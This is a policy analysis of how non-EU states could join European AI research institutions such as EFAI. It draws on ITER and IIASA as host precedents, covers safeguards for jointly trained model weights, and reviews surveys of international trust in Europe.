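EFAI is closer to what advocates of a CERN for AI describe, because a group of governments founded it to do research together. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators, with the Commission. It presents the laboratory as a way to advance "sovereign" European research, which suggests that the founders want to depend less on others. That doesn't rule out foreign members, but admitting them was probably not the founders' first concern.

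The governments are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several EU states run shared digital infrastructure. It would pool national and European public computing time. The consortium would be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit company under European law that would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Libnanews reports that each government must still complete its national procedures, and that the founders plan to announce more contributors when operations start in the second quarter of 2027.

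AMD, the American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have already joined as private partners and promised more than €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to the Polish newspaper Super Express. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's head, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members sit as individuals and do not represent their employers or countries.

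Both Libnanews and Super Express report that the initiative will be open to further states. Under Decision 2022/2481, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, any EU state that contributes may join an existing EDIC at any time on "fair and reasonable terms". An EU state that contributes nothing may become an observer without a vote. EFAI's founders would therefore have to admit other EU governments even without the announcement, so the promise adds something only if it extends to governments outside the EU.

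The decision does allow that, under three conditions:

- The country must have association to an EU programme that the Commission manages directly and that supports the EU's digital transformation.
- Its participation must be "necessary" to help the EU and its member states reach their digital objectives and targets.
- The consortium's own statutes must open membership to third countries.

A country associated with Horizon Europe, such as Canada, probably meets the association condition because that programme funds digital research, though the decision doesn't list which programmes count. It is harder to predict whether a country would meet the necessity condition. The targets concern digital skills, infrastructure, business and public services in the EU by 2030. A government that offered a large computer or expertise the project lacked could argue that its participation is necessary. A poorer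 country that wanted to join in order to learn, or a rival whose presence would build trust, would struggle to show that Europe's targets depend on its participation. The necessity condition therefore suits a project meant to strengthen Europe better than one meant to promote global cooperation.

EFAI's founders control its statutes. They could include a right for associated countries to apply, or leave those countries out and amend the statutes later. The Commission has to approve a new consortium and can object to a later amendment within 60 days, so the founders cannot admit an outsider against its wishes.

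A third country that joins may have a vote. The decision requires only that the EU states together hold a majority in the assembly of members, which has full decision-making power, including over the budget. With seven EU members and one vote per member, all other members, including any companies or international organisations, could hold at most six votes between them. Even if Japan paid half the costs, it and the other non-EU members would always be in the minority.

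Minority votes can still matter because EU governments often disagree. If four founders wanted one thing and three another, one outsider siding with the three could produce a tie, and two could reverse the result. But the outsiders would always need the support of at least one EU government to pass anything, whereas the EU governments voting together would not need them. The Commission attends without a vote, but it gains a veto over EU-funded activities if a centrally managed EU programme contributes money.

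Membership has so far been narrower than the law allows. Four EU governments applied in July 2025 for a consortium on digital commons (shared and openly available digital resources), and the European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2170* (2025) set it up less than four months later. A consortium for education, launched in November 2026, has eight members, all from the EU, according to Calea Europeană's *Roxana Mînzatu, la lansarea consorțiului european EDU-EDIC*. The decision does not automatically apply even to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply much of EU law through the European Economic Area. In April 2024 they were still examining whether to adopt it, according to *Decision (EU) 2022/2481 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a record kept by EFTA, the trade association to which they and Switzerland belong.

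The digital commons consortium took four months, which suggests that EFAI's timetable is feasible if its founders apply soon. They may prefer to settle the statutes among themselves and decide later whether to admit outsiders, since every extra government adds its own demands and national procedure. CERN's early members did much the same when they left the wording on non-European states vague. EFAI's founders have less freedom to be vague, because the EU decision requires the statutes to specify whether third countries may join.

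An outside government would also want to know what members would get, but the founders have settled little about this. Libnanews reports that they promise open science and also hope to create companies from the results, but haven't fixed the licences for publications, models or model weights. If the laboratory publishes its weights, non-members get its main product free, as they do CERN's results. If it keeps them for members or partner companies, membership becomes valuable, and the founders will be more careful about whom they admit.

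The first programme covers models of the physical world, new ways of training, simulation and tools for science. These could matter a great deal, but they do not match what most outsiders would want from a frontier or safety project. A government that wants a rival to the best American models, or a place to test those models, will not find either there yet.

Earlier plans suggest that wider membership was at least considered. EFAI appears to have grown out of a French and German proposal with the Commission for a Frontier AI Initiative, which the Centre for Future Generations, in *Frontier AI initiative*, expected to start in the first quarter of 2026. The proposal referred to "European and international partners", and the Centre suggested Canadian, Swiss and British participants. EFAI includes five more EU governments and an American chip supplier, but no government from outside the EU.

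### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The Centre's earlier *Building CERN for AI* is the fullest plan for including non-EU countries in a European institution from the start. It proposes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as trusted partners among the founders because London, Zurich and Toronto are centres of AI research, all three countries can help fund it, and Britain and Canada already have government institutes that test AI for safety. Admitting them at once would also show later applicants that the entry criteria work.

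Each government would have one representative on the governing body, the Member Representative Board. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, meaning a majority well above half. The Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. The board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve any large increase in the scale or distribution of models. The executive director would run the institution day to day without political interference, an arrangement the Centre takes from the European Space Agency.

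Two boards of independent experts would advise the governments. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution, publish some of its findings and prepare a plan for tightening oversight as models become more powerful. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to scale up or release, and would check whether staff follow the safety and security rules. The Centre hopes this would let politicians make the major decisions without relying on the institution's own staff for technical judgement.

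Partial members would not get the most sensitive models, but they could use products that run on the institution's servers, without receiving the weights. A company could lose access even if its home country were a full member, for example because it has ties to a government that the members distrust. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under security rules.

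A current member would sponsor each applicant and guide it through the talks, a method the Centre borrows from a trade agreement involving Singapore. The founders would keep strong control over expansion. Changes to expansion policy could require a supermajority of all full members and a second supermajority of the founders, whereas CERN's convention gives its founders no separate vote. The members could suspend a country's votes, cut its access to technology or expel it for passing technology on without permission or for deliberately obstructing the work.

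A later member would therefore join an institution it could never reshape without the original group's agreement. This precaution is reasonable when the product is dangerous, but it reduces what the institution can offer a country like Japan or South Korea, which could supply as much money and talent as Canada.

The Centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit advocacy group, to compare six models for the legal basis, including CERN's treaty, EuroHPC, the European Research Council and Imec, a Belgian research institute. The Centre's conditions included quick set-up, flexible pay, both public and private funding, public control and full membership for like-minded countries outside the EU. A Joint Undertaking under Article 187 fitted these best. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, began operating ten months after it was proposed, while the Centre expected a new treaty organisation to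 take years.

Canada's entry into EuroHPC, after the blueprint appeared, supports the Centre's choice by showing that a Joint Undertaking can include a country across the Atlantic. But participation in EuroHPC falls short of what the Centre means by a founding member. The Council of the European Union adopts the regulation that sets up a Joint Undertaking, so the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada could negotiate over the text but not vote on it. The blueprint's double supermajority also could not bind the EU's lawmakers, who could change the regulation later. The three countries would therefore be members from the first day but would lack a founding group's power to write the rules.

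The EU could reassure non-EU states with a separate agreement that fixes their votes and their access to models, but negotiating it would use up some of the time that Article 187 saves. The Centre also warns that EuroHPC adopted nationality requirements and other restrictive terms for its staff and has had trouble recruiting. A project that kept such requirements would accept money from Canada and Switzerland while making their engineers harder to hire.

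### Switzerland's position

Switzerland is a good test of how open European AI initiatives are to other states, because it is rich, close, strong in AI research and home to CERN. A wider dispute with the EU kept it from associating to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for several years, and the Commission announced only in November 2023 that exploratory talks could begin. In early 2025 a Commission spokeswoman said that the "CERN for AI" was normally for EU countries.

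Switzerland's position has since improved. Its researchers and companies have an AI Factory Antenna, and it is a EuroHPC participating state with a seat on the board. When the gigafactories open, Swiss users should have access on the same terms as Canadian ones. The Commission had applied the CERN label mainly to the gigafactories, so this access would let Switzerland use the project from which it had seemed excluded. However, Switzerland has no site and has not signed the agreement to buy computing time.

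Switzerland has not joined EFAI, although Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, sits on its advisory committee in a personal capacity. Switzerland's place in EuroHPC suggests that it has the kind of association an EDIC requires, so its government could probably apply if the statutes allow third countries. The necessity condition might still be an obstacle. Swiss research would clearly help the laboratory, but the founders already have access to some of it without giving Switzerland a vote.

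The 2025 exclusion was not final, but it was more than a misunderstanding. The Commission has been willing to let Switzerland use European machines, but EU governments have so far reserved the founding of new institutions for themselves. Switzerland's years outside Horizon Europe are another reason for caution, since a partner whose place in an AI project depended on association could lose it over a dispute unrelated to AI.

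### What Japan, India and Brazil could obtain

Japan could follow Canada's path most easily. It was negotiating association with Horizon Europe in 2023, and once associated it could seek a place in EuroHPC and would meet one of the conditions for EFAI. Canada joined EuroHPC about four years after starting its Horizon Europe talks. Japan would probably gain less than Canada, because it already has some of the world's most powerful public supercomputers. Its reason to join would have to be joint research or a say in European decisions, and only EFAI might offer much of either.

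India and Brazil would have to become associated with another programme before they could join Europe's AI bodies, whereas both became associate members of CERN directly. India's gains from the EU's AI plans concern worker mobility rather than institutions. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that an office opened in February 2026 to make it easier for technology workers to move between India and the EU. The office helps individual engineers, and it may help European employers more than it helps the Indian government build its own AI capacity.

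India and Brazil would also find the necessity test harder to meet than Japan would, unless they offered something that Europe lacks. Large markets, data in many languages and skilled engineers might qualify. It would not be enough to argue that, in fairness, countries affected by powerful AI should share in governing it, although this is one of the better reasons for making a safety project international.

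European governments are free to offer other states more. Decision 2022/2481 allows member states to carry out joint projects independently, without an EDIC or a Joint Undertaking. The seven founders of EFAI, or any other group, could sign a treaty with Japan, India and Brazil that gave each country an equal vote and required no prior association. They would give up the ready-made legal status of an EDIC and the Commission's role in setting it up, and might find it harder to get European computing time. They would also have to agree to let outsiders outvote them, which no European AI initiative has yet done.

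## What a host controls: ITER and IIASA

When states put a joint project in one country, only that country's police, courts and power grid can reach it. The host usually provides land, roads and electricity, and often a larger share of the money, in return for jobs, contracts and prestige. It also signs a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the new organisation that limits what local officials may do on the site and makes it easier for foreign staff to live there. Outsiders would trust a European host with an AI project only if they expected it to keep such an agreement during a serious quarrel.

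Two projects in Europe have had rivals among their members. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, belongs to the EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought American and Soviet scientists together during the Cold War.

### How France won ITER

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, can produce useful energy on Earth. The French senator Pintat (2008), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, traces the project to a Soviet proposal at the 1985 Geneva summit. The United States left in 1998 and returned in January 2003, when China also joined. South Korea followed later that year, and India in December 2005.

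Canada, Spain, Japan and France all wanted to host the reactor. Spain gave up its bid in 2003 in exchange for the agency that manages Europe's contribution, which is now in Barcelona. The choice was then between Cadarache in Provence and Rokkasho in Japan, and in June 2005 the members chose Cadarache. Japan received a fifth of the staff posts, a fifth of the industrial contracts and the right to propose the project's head, and it proposed Kaname Ikeda. Europe also agreed to pay half of an extra research programme worth about €700 million. According to Pintat, the settlement also reserved for Japan the prototype power plant that is meant to follow ITER.

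Europe also pays the largest share of the construction cost, about 45%, while the other six members pay about 9% each. Its share of the operating and dismantling costs is lower, at 34%. France provides about 9% of the construction money through the EU, as much as the United States or China. It also agreed to pay about €215 million to prepare the site, and Pintat put France's total commitment at about €1.3 billion. He expected 500 direct jobs during construction and 1,000 once the reactor was running.

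The site contest shows that a host has to make concessions to secure its position, and that the losing bidder can gain a lot by giving way. If a European government wanted to host an AI data centre that Canada or Japan also wanted, it could offer the losing country the directorship, a second site or a share of the contracts.

### What France may and may not do

ITER legally has two hosts. According to ITER, the "host party" is Euratom, the EU's sister organisation for nuclear energy, which signed the founding treaty for Europe. France is the "host state" but not a party to the treaty, so it signed a separate headquarters agreement in 2007.

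The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), ITER's founding treaty, obliges the host to supply the land free of charge. The host must also bring water and up to 500 megawatts of electricity to the site boundary, adapt the roads from the port of Marseille and set up an international school. After ten years, any member except the host may withdraw, so Europe cannot leave the project and keep the reactor.

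*Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) sets out the terms for ITER on French territory. ITER's buildings and archives are inviolable, so French officials normally need the director general's consent to enter the buildings. French courts can't try the organisation or enforce judgments against it, except in a few cases such as road accidents. No authority may requisition or confiscate its property or censor its official communications. Foreign staff need neither a work permit nor a residence permit, and in an international crisis they get the same help as diplomats to return home. Either France or ITER can take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration.

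A parallel treaty, ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, protects the organisation's property in other members' territory as well. The United States is the only member that did not sign it.

Despite these immunities, ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and protection against malicious acts. French inspectors may make five to ten nuclear safety visits a year, and more if they find something wrong. If ITER breaks the rules and the two sides can't agree on a remedy, France can impose one. In an emergency, France can order the facility to stop operating. ITER's council, where votes reflect contributions, also needs Euratom's agreement for any decision on these matters.

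The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, used its powers over ITER in January 2022, when it refused to lift a "hold point", a stage that a builder may not pass without permission. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier 2022) describes hold points as a customary part of licensing any nuclear installation. The refusal prevented ITER from welding together the first two sections of its vacuum vessel, a step that engineers regard as irreversible, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. ASN wanted a new file covering dimensional faults in the first sections, the behaviour of the building's structure, and the exposure of workers and the public to radiation.

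The members had no vote on that decision, and there is no sign that France used it to gain an advantage over them. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator's successor helped the project by exempting the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment. ITER's members evidently accept that a host must be able to stop a dangerous machine. That is easier to accept because nuclear regulators work to known standards, so members can tell a safety order from a pretext.

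### Paying in parts

ITER's members contribute little money and instead supply components, systems or buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member has an agency that orders its parts, usually from domestic companies. Governments like the arrangement because the money stays at home and their industries learn to build fusion reactors.

ITER has cost more and taken longer than planned. When the members signed the treaty in 2006, CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* gave a construction cost of €5 billion and a start in 2016. By 2010 the estimate was around €15 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, and in 2014 an independent report found the project in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. The 2024 plan adds €5 billion and puts the first research operations in 2034, according to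 Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. Fusion with the intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, is due in 2039. Nobody can state the total cost exactly, partly because so much of it is for parts that members pay for themselves, as IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* points out.

Critics blame much of this on the way members contribute. ITER's central organisation has to assemble parts that it didn't order, from suppliers it can't dismiss. For example, South Korea and Europe each made some of the vacuum vessel's nine sections, which must fit closely enough to be welded. But ITER would probably have been late in any case. No one has built such a machine before, and Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* also mentions the pandemic and uncertainty over the war in Ukraine.

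Work has gone better recently. ITER installed the sixth of nine sections in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026), and Europe finished its last section that autumn (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

Because chips age quickly, an AI project couldn't survive delays like ITER's and would do better to collect money and let one buyer order the whole cluster. But it would then lose an advantage of ITER's arrangement, in which Europe has a strong reason to treat other members well because it can't finish the reactor without the parts they make. Once the chips in a data centre are running, the host can keep using them without its partners, at least until the next generation comes out.

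### Russia's place in ITER

Russia was still one of ITER's seven full members in June 2026, more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine (ITER, 2026). Russia shipped a Russian-built ring-shaped magnet for the reactor from St Petersburg in November 2022, after EU sanctions had cut off most trade in technology. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes the continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma for Brussels.

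ITER's members can't exclude Russia by letting an agreement lapse, as CERN did. Their treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and every member must ratify any amendment. Russia's contributions also gave the other members a practical reason to keep it in the project. A state that fears exclusion from an AI project would therefore want full membership under a treaty like ITER's, and a part in the work that the others can't easily replace.

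This is encouraging evidence for anyone deciding whether to trust Europe as host, because the EU has kept its promises to a country it regards as a threat. But some partners will worry more that in 2022, during the same war, EU governments froze roughly €200 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held in Belgium. Europe had good reasons, and it froze the money rather than confiscating it, but Russia had assumed that central bank reserves were safe. A government considering an AI project in Europe would have to guess whether the EU would keep its commitments on model weights, as it has at ITER, or block access to them, as it did with the reserves.

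### IIASA: a neutral host and an unreliable member

IIASA originated in 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore a joint research institute with the Soviet Union. Bundy negotiated mainly with Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet official for science, and in October 1972 scientific organisations from twelve countries signed a charter in London. The members were bodies such as the American National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, not governments, so organisations from East and West Germany could both take part without their governments settling relations with each other.

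The institute was to use mathematical models to study problems that industrial countries shared, such as energy supply and pollution. Austria had declared itself permanently neutral in 1955 and already hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency. France also offered a site, but it was still a member of NATO, though it had left the alliance's military command. Austria restored a former imperial palace at Laxenburg and charged the institute a nominal rent for it. The founders balanced the leading posts between the two sides, with the American Howard Raiffa as first director and the Soviet official Gvishiani as chairman of the council.

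IIASA's best-known success was its work on acid rain. Its researchers built a computer model, RAINS, that estimated how much sulphur each European country emitted, where it fell and what it would cost to reduce. Governments on both sides of the former Iron Curtain used the model to negotiate a 1994 protocol that set different limits for different countries. They could use it because scientists from both sides had helped to build it and could check how it worked.

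The Reagan administration stopped funding American membership in IIASA in the early 1980s, partly to save money and partly because officials suspected that the Soviet Union was using the institute to gather intelligence. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with mostly private money, and government funding returned only around the end of the Cold War.

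Austria could not stop Washington from withdrawing. A neutral host can assure members that it won't use the site against them, but it can't make them stay or keep funding the project. The institute survived because it cost little to run and because its members weren't governments, so a private body could take Washington's place. A frontier AI project that lost a major funder would be much harder to rescue. A safety project could more easily copy the institute's design, with national academies or testing institutes as members.

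Austria's neutrality also offers outsiders less today than it did in 1972. Austria joined the EU in 1995, so a data centre at Laxenburg would be subject to the same EU data law, trade rules and sanctions as one in Germany.

### A model trained on EU soil

Suppose that a dozen states, seven from the EU and five from outside, train a frontier model in a data centre in one EU country. The project has about 100,000 chips and a single full copy of the model weights. Then the EU and one of the outside partners fall out. The host country and the EU could do several things that the other partners could not:

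- **Cut the power.** Such a cluster draws well over 100 megawatts, which is about what Europe undertook to provide to ITER continuously. The host could disconnect it or give other users priority in a shortage.
- **Take the weights.** The police or an intelligence service could enter the building and copy them. Partners would notice if someone removed a reactor part, but they might never learn of a copy.
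- **Apply its courts.** A judge could freeze the project's assets or order it to stop using a model. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.
- **Apply data and AI law.** In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about a month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, although the act largely exempts research before a model's release.
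- **Block exports.** In EU law, sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export. The EU's control list doesn't name model weights as such, but a member state may add its own controls on grounds of public security.
- **Refuse visas.** The partner's engineers would lose access to the site, and the project would lose their skills.

Partners would need promises from both the national government and the EU. The national government controls the police, the power supply and long-stay visas, while most of the data, AI and trade rules come from the EU. ITER is a useful model because it binds both a host party and a host state.

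The other partners would have some power too, since they could withhold money, staff and data. American export rules that follow the chips would also give Washington influence over the machines even if another country hosted them. None of this would get the weights back. If the host took the weights, no state would trust it with a second project. That threat protects partners well while the host gains more from the project than from winning the dispute, but it protects them least if the model turns out to be extremely powerful, because the host then has the most to gain by keeping it.

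### Treaty immunity

Immunity has the longest record of the available safeguards. For decades it has protected CERN and ITER from local lawsuits, taxes and unwanted searches. It can also cover data. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to host a "data embassy" for Estonia, a server room with backup copies of Estonian government records, and granted it much the same inviolability as a diplomatic mission. This arrangement is the closest precedent for protecting model weights on EU soil, though no dispute between the two countries has tested it.

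A determined host can still break its promises. The United States had promised not to obstruct travel to the United Nations in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An AI project would be harder to move because it would have to leave its chips behind, whereas the delegates needed only a hall.

Such immunity also depends on the project's legal form. EFAI's laboratory is to be a company, which would not have it. A Joint Undertaking, the form the Centre for Future Generations prefers, shares the EU's privileges, so nobody may seize its property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. This would protect outside partners from national courts, but the EU's courts would still decide their disputes with the EU. A separate treaty with arbitration outside the EU's courts, as ITER has, would protect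 partners better.

The founders would also have to write a safety exception, since Europe could hardly agree to leave a dangerous model running just because its owner had immunity. But experts agree much less about what makes a model unsafe than about how thick a reactor's walls should be, so a host could more easily present a political decision as a safety measure. The partners could limit this with a cap on routine inspections, as at ITER, and a rule that any emergency shutdown lapses after some weeks unless independent experts confirm it.

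### Sites in several countries

The partners could spread the chips over three or four countries, so that no single government could stop the work. Developers have already trained models across separate sites. In 2023 Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one of its own data centres, connected by fast private links. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a much smaller model, with ten billion parameters, on machines on three continents. But no developer is known to have trained a leading model on machines that several governments control separately.

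If the project runs at several sites and each holds a full copy of the model's weights, work can continue when one host cuts the power, but every host has a copy it could take. The partners could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that none holds the whole model. The sites would then have to exchange results constantly, which is slow over long distances, and any one of them could halt the training.

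Four sites inside the EU would not protect an outside partner in a dispute with the EU as a whole. For that, at least one site would have to be outside the EU, in a country such as Canada or Japan. A safety project could do this cheaply, because its sites would not need to synchronize their work.

### Weights that no single party can use

Encryption could prevent a host from using weights that it had taken. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key and divide the key among the partners, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that eight of the twelve states must agree before anyone can use the model. The project picks a curve at random from the family

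f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₇x⁷,

where s is the key and the other coefficients are random numbers, and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Each state receives one point on the curve. Any eight points determine the curve and therefore reveal s. Seven points are consistent with every possible value of s, so seven states together learn nothing.

With these numbers, the seven EU states could not unlock the model without an outside partner, and the five outsiders could block its use by acting together. A higher threshold would protect small groups better but make deadlock more likely. With a threshold of twelve, one state that lost its share or quit in a dispute could lock everyone out permanently.

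The mathematics is sound, and organisations already rely on it or on similar arrangements. The body that manages the internet's address system can use its main signing key only when at least three of seven designated volunteers are present. But that key is used in short ceremonies a few times a year, whereas a model's weights have to be decrypted in a chip's memory whenever anyone trains or runs the model, and the host has physical access to the chips.

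Chipmakers offer a partial answer called confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts any data that leaves its protected area and proves to a remote user which program it is running. In 2025 researchers broke versions made by Intel and AMD by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. A government could do at least as much. Other methods compute on secret data while it stays split into pieces, but they are far too slow to train a large model.

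Divided keys can therefore protect a finished model in storage, such as an emergency backup. No one has shown that they can protect a model in use from the government that controls the building. Until someone solves that problem, partners could keep inspectors at the site around the clock. The inspectors might not prevent a seizure, but the host could no longer copy the weights in secret.

### Votes that do not depend on location

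Founders can easily write a rule that gives the host no extra vote, and such a rule has worked at CERN. ITER's founders required unanimity for the most important decisions, such as setting the total budget, choosing the director general and admitting new members, so Europe can't make these decisions over another member's objection, even though it pays the most.

Location can still influence votes indirectly. ITER's votes follow contributions, and Europe's contribution is large because it wanted to be the host. An AI project that let governments buy the site with a bigger payment and weighted votes by payment would give its host the same advantage. The founders could prevent this by not counting the host's extra payment towards its votes. That wouldn't fully work in an EDIC, which guarantees EU states a majority of votes.

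Voting rules also only determine what the partners are supposed to do. If the council voted eleven to one to keep training, with the host opposed, the host could still turn off the electricity. Equal votes would be most useful for decisions that need several governments to act, such as releasing the weights, admitting a member or buying the next generation of chips. A host that ignored the other members on those decisions would lose their funding and be left with an ageing data centre.

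## Whether Europe is neutral, given its ties to the United States

A headquarters agreement can protect partners from the host's own police and courts, but it helps much less if a stronger ally pressures the host. A government such as Indonesia's or China's, considering sending money or scientists to a European AI project, would want to know whether Europe would exclude it if the United States asked. People who call Europe a neutral host for AI usually mean that Europe would refuse, or at least that other governments believe it would.

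### Three meanings of neutrality

Neutrality can be a legal status. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not let either side in a war move troops across its territory, and if it restricts arms exports, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides. The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815. Austria adopted the status in 1955, and Malta wrote neutrality into its constitution in 1987. Ireland follows a policy of military neutrality that is not based on a treaty.

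A state with no special status can also be neutral in its conduct, by applying the same rules to both rivals in one field, such as admission to a laboratory, whatever it thinks of them. Neutrality can also be a reputation, which depends on what other governments believe.

A state can remain legally neutral and still lose its reputation for neutrality. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in February 2022 and maintained that this was compatible with its neutrality, because the Hague rules cover military help and not ordinary trade. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

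The EU is not legally neutral and could not easily become so. Of its 27 members, 23 belong to NATO, the US-led military alliance. The EU's treaty obliges members to help one another if attacked, with an allowance for neutral members, and EU sanctions bind all members, including neutral Austria and Malta. All seven founders of EFAI belong to NATO, which Finland joined only in 2023.

The Hague rules on neutrality apply in wartime, so even Switzerland has no legal duty in peacetime to treat Chinese and American engineers alike. Legal neutrality would matter if the United States and China went to war, because a neutral host would then have a legal ground for resisting demands from either side. Short of war, the case for Europe depends on its conduct and reputation.

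### Polls on trust in Europe

The most useful evidence on reputation comes from Southeast Asia, where most governments trade heavily with China and several rely on the United States for security. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, surveys the region's officials, academics, business people and journalists every year. The latest edition, *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus et al., 2026), surveyed 2,008 people from the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in January and February 2026.

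Respondents were asked whom they would choose as their "preferred and trusted strategic partner" if ASEAN looked for third parties to hedge against the rivalry between the United States and China. The EU came first with 37.7%, followed by Japan with 34.2%. Australia, India, Britain and South Korea each got less than 10%.

The EU's lead over Japan is smaller than it looks. The institute gives every country equal weight, and this year's average included Timor-Leste for the first time. Its respondents, about 3% of the total, favoured the EU by almost two to one. Without them, the EU leads Japan by 36.6% to 35.1%, compared with 36.3% to 29.6% in 2025. The respondents are also not a random sample, and even in a random sample of that size, a gap of up to 3.7 points could be due to chance. The fairest description of the result is a tie between the EU and Japan, with everyone else far behind.

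Respondents also rated their confidence that each power would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. The EU scored 55.9%, above both rivals, the United States (44.0%) and China (39.8%). Japan scored 65.6% and India 38.5%. Trust in the EU had risen by four points in a year.

African opinion is less favourable to Europe. Afrobarometer, a network that runs surveys across the continent, asked people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 about the influence of outside powers on their country. Its report *African insights 2026* (2026) found that 62% considered China's influence positive, compared with 52% for the United States and 50% for the EU. Few people rated any of them negatively. *African Perceptions of China, US and Russia* (Shinn, 2026), citing the same surveys, puts the negative ratings at 17% for both the EU and China and 20% for the United States. People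 who liked one power often liked the others as well, so a European project would not have to win Africans away from China.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump is making China great again* reports a November 2025 poll of 25,949 people in 21 countries. Most Chinese respondents thought the EU's policies towards their country differed from those of the United States, whereas most had previously thought them similar. Brazil was the only other country where a majority saw a difference, though the share had grown in India too. In China, 61% regarded the United States as a threat and 19% regarded the EU as one.

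The Chinese figures call for caution because the pollsters reached only residents of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and some people may not have felt free to answer honestly. Chinese leaders also don't have to follow public opinion when they decide whom to trust with a model.

| Respondents | What they rated | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people, 2026 | Confidence that it will do the right thing globally | 55.9% | 44.0% | 39.8% |
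| Adults in 38 African countries, 2024–2025 | Its influence on their country is positive | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| Residents of four Chinese cities, 2025 | It is a threat to China | 19% | 61% | – |

All these questions concern general attitudes. Someone who trusts the EU to uphold international law might still object to storing the only copy of a shared model in Germany.

### Reasons for distrust

Lin and colleagues also asked the 485 respondents who had little or no confidence in the EU to choose a reason. The most common reason, chosen by 35.1%, was that the EU is too distracted by its own affairs, and 25.7% thought it lacked the capacity or political will to lead. Both reasons reflect doubt that Europe would deliver rather than concern about bias. The list of reasons did not include closeness to the United States, so we can't know from this survey how many respondents hold that against Europe.

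A further 16.5% feared that Europe could use its positions on the environment, human rights and climate change against their country's interests, up from 9.9% in 2025. Indonesia is the only ASEAN country where more respondents distrust the EU than trust it, by 40.3% to 37.3%. It has fought the EU for years over environmental rules that affect its palm oil. Yet Indonesians who distrusted the EU were more likely to call it irresponsible or unreliable than to complain about its environmental and human rights policies. Indonesians still chose the EU as a hedging partner more often than any other, which suggests that people can prefer Europe without trusting it much.

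Colonial history probably also plays a part. Only 41% of Africans surveyed by Afrobarometer welcomed the influence of their former colonial power, nine points fewer than welcomed the EU's. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all founders of EFAI, once ruled colonies in Africa or Asia. An African government might therefore find it easier to join a project that visibly belonged to the EU than one that France appeared to run. Trade doesn't remove the suspicion. The EU accounts for nearly 60% of Tunisia's trade, but Adou (2026) found that Tunisians were divided on international trade and wary of Western influence.

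Many governments also dislike how Europe uses sanctions. Among Africans who had heard of the war in Ukraine, 72% wanted their countries to stay neutral. The EU has sided with Ukraine, and the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) reaffirms its leaders' "unwavering support" and calls the EU and the UK "like-minded". The EU had good reasons to support Ukraine, and a host can take sides in one dispute and be fair in another. But a government that expects to quarrel with Europe one day will remember that Europe froze the Russian central bank's reserves.

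### Ties to Washington

Europe relies on American weapons, intelligence and nuclear deterrence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has deepened that reliance in the short run, because European governments are rearming partly with American equipment. Libertatea's *La un an de la acordul comercial dintre SUA și UE*, citing the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that American arms exports to Europe more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. This reliance could let an American president stop a European AI project from admitting China without explicitly threatening to withdraw troops from Germany.

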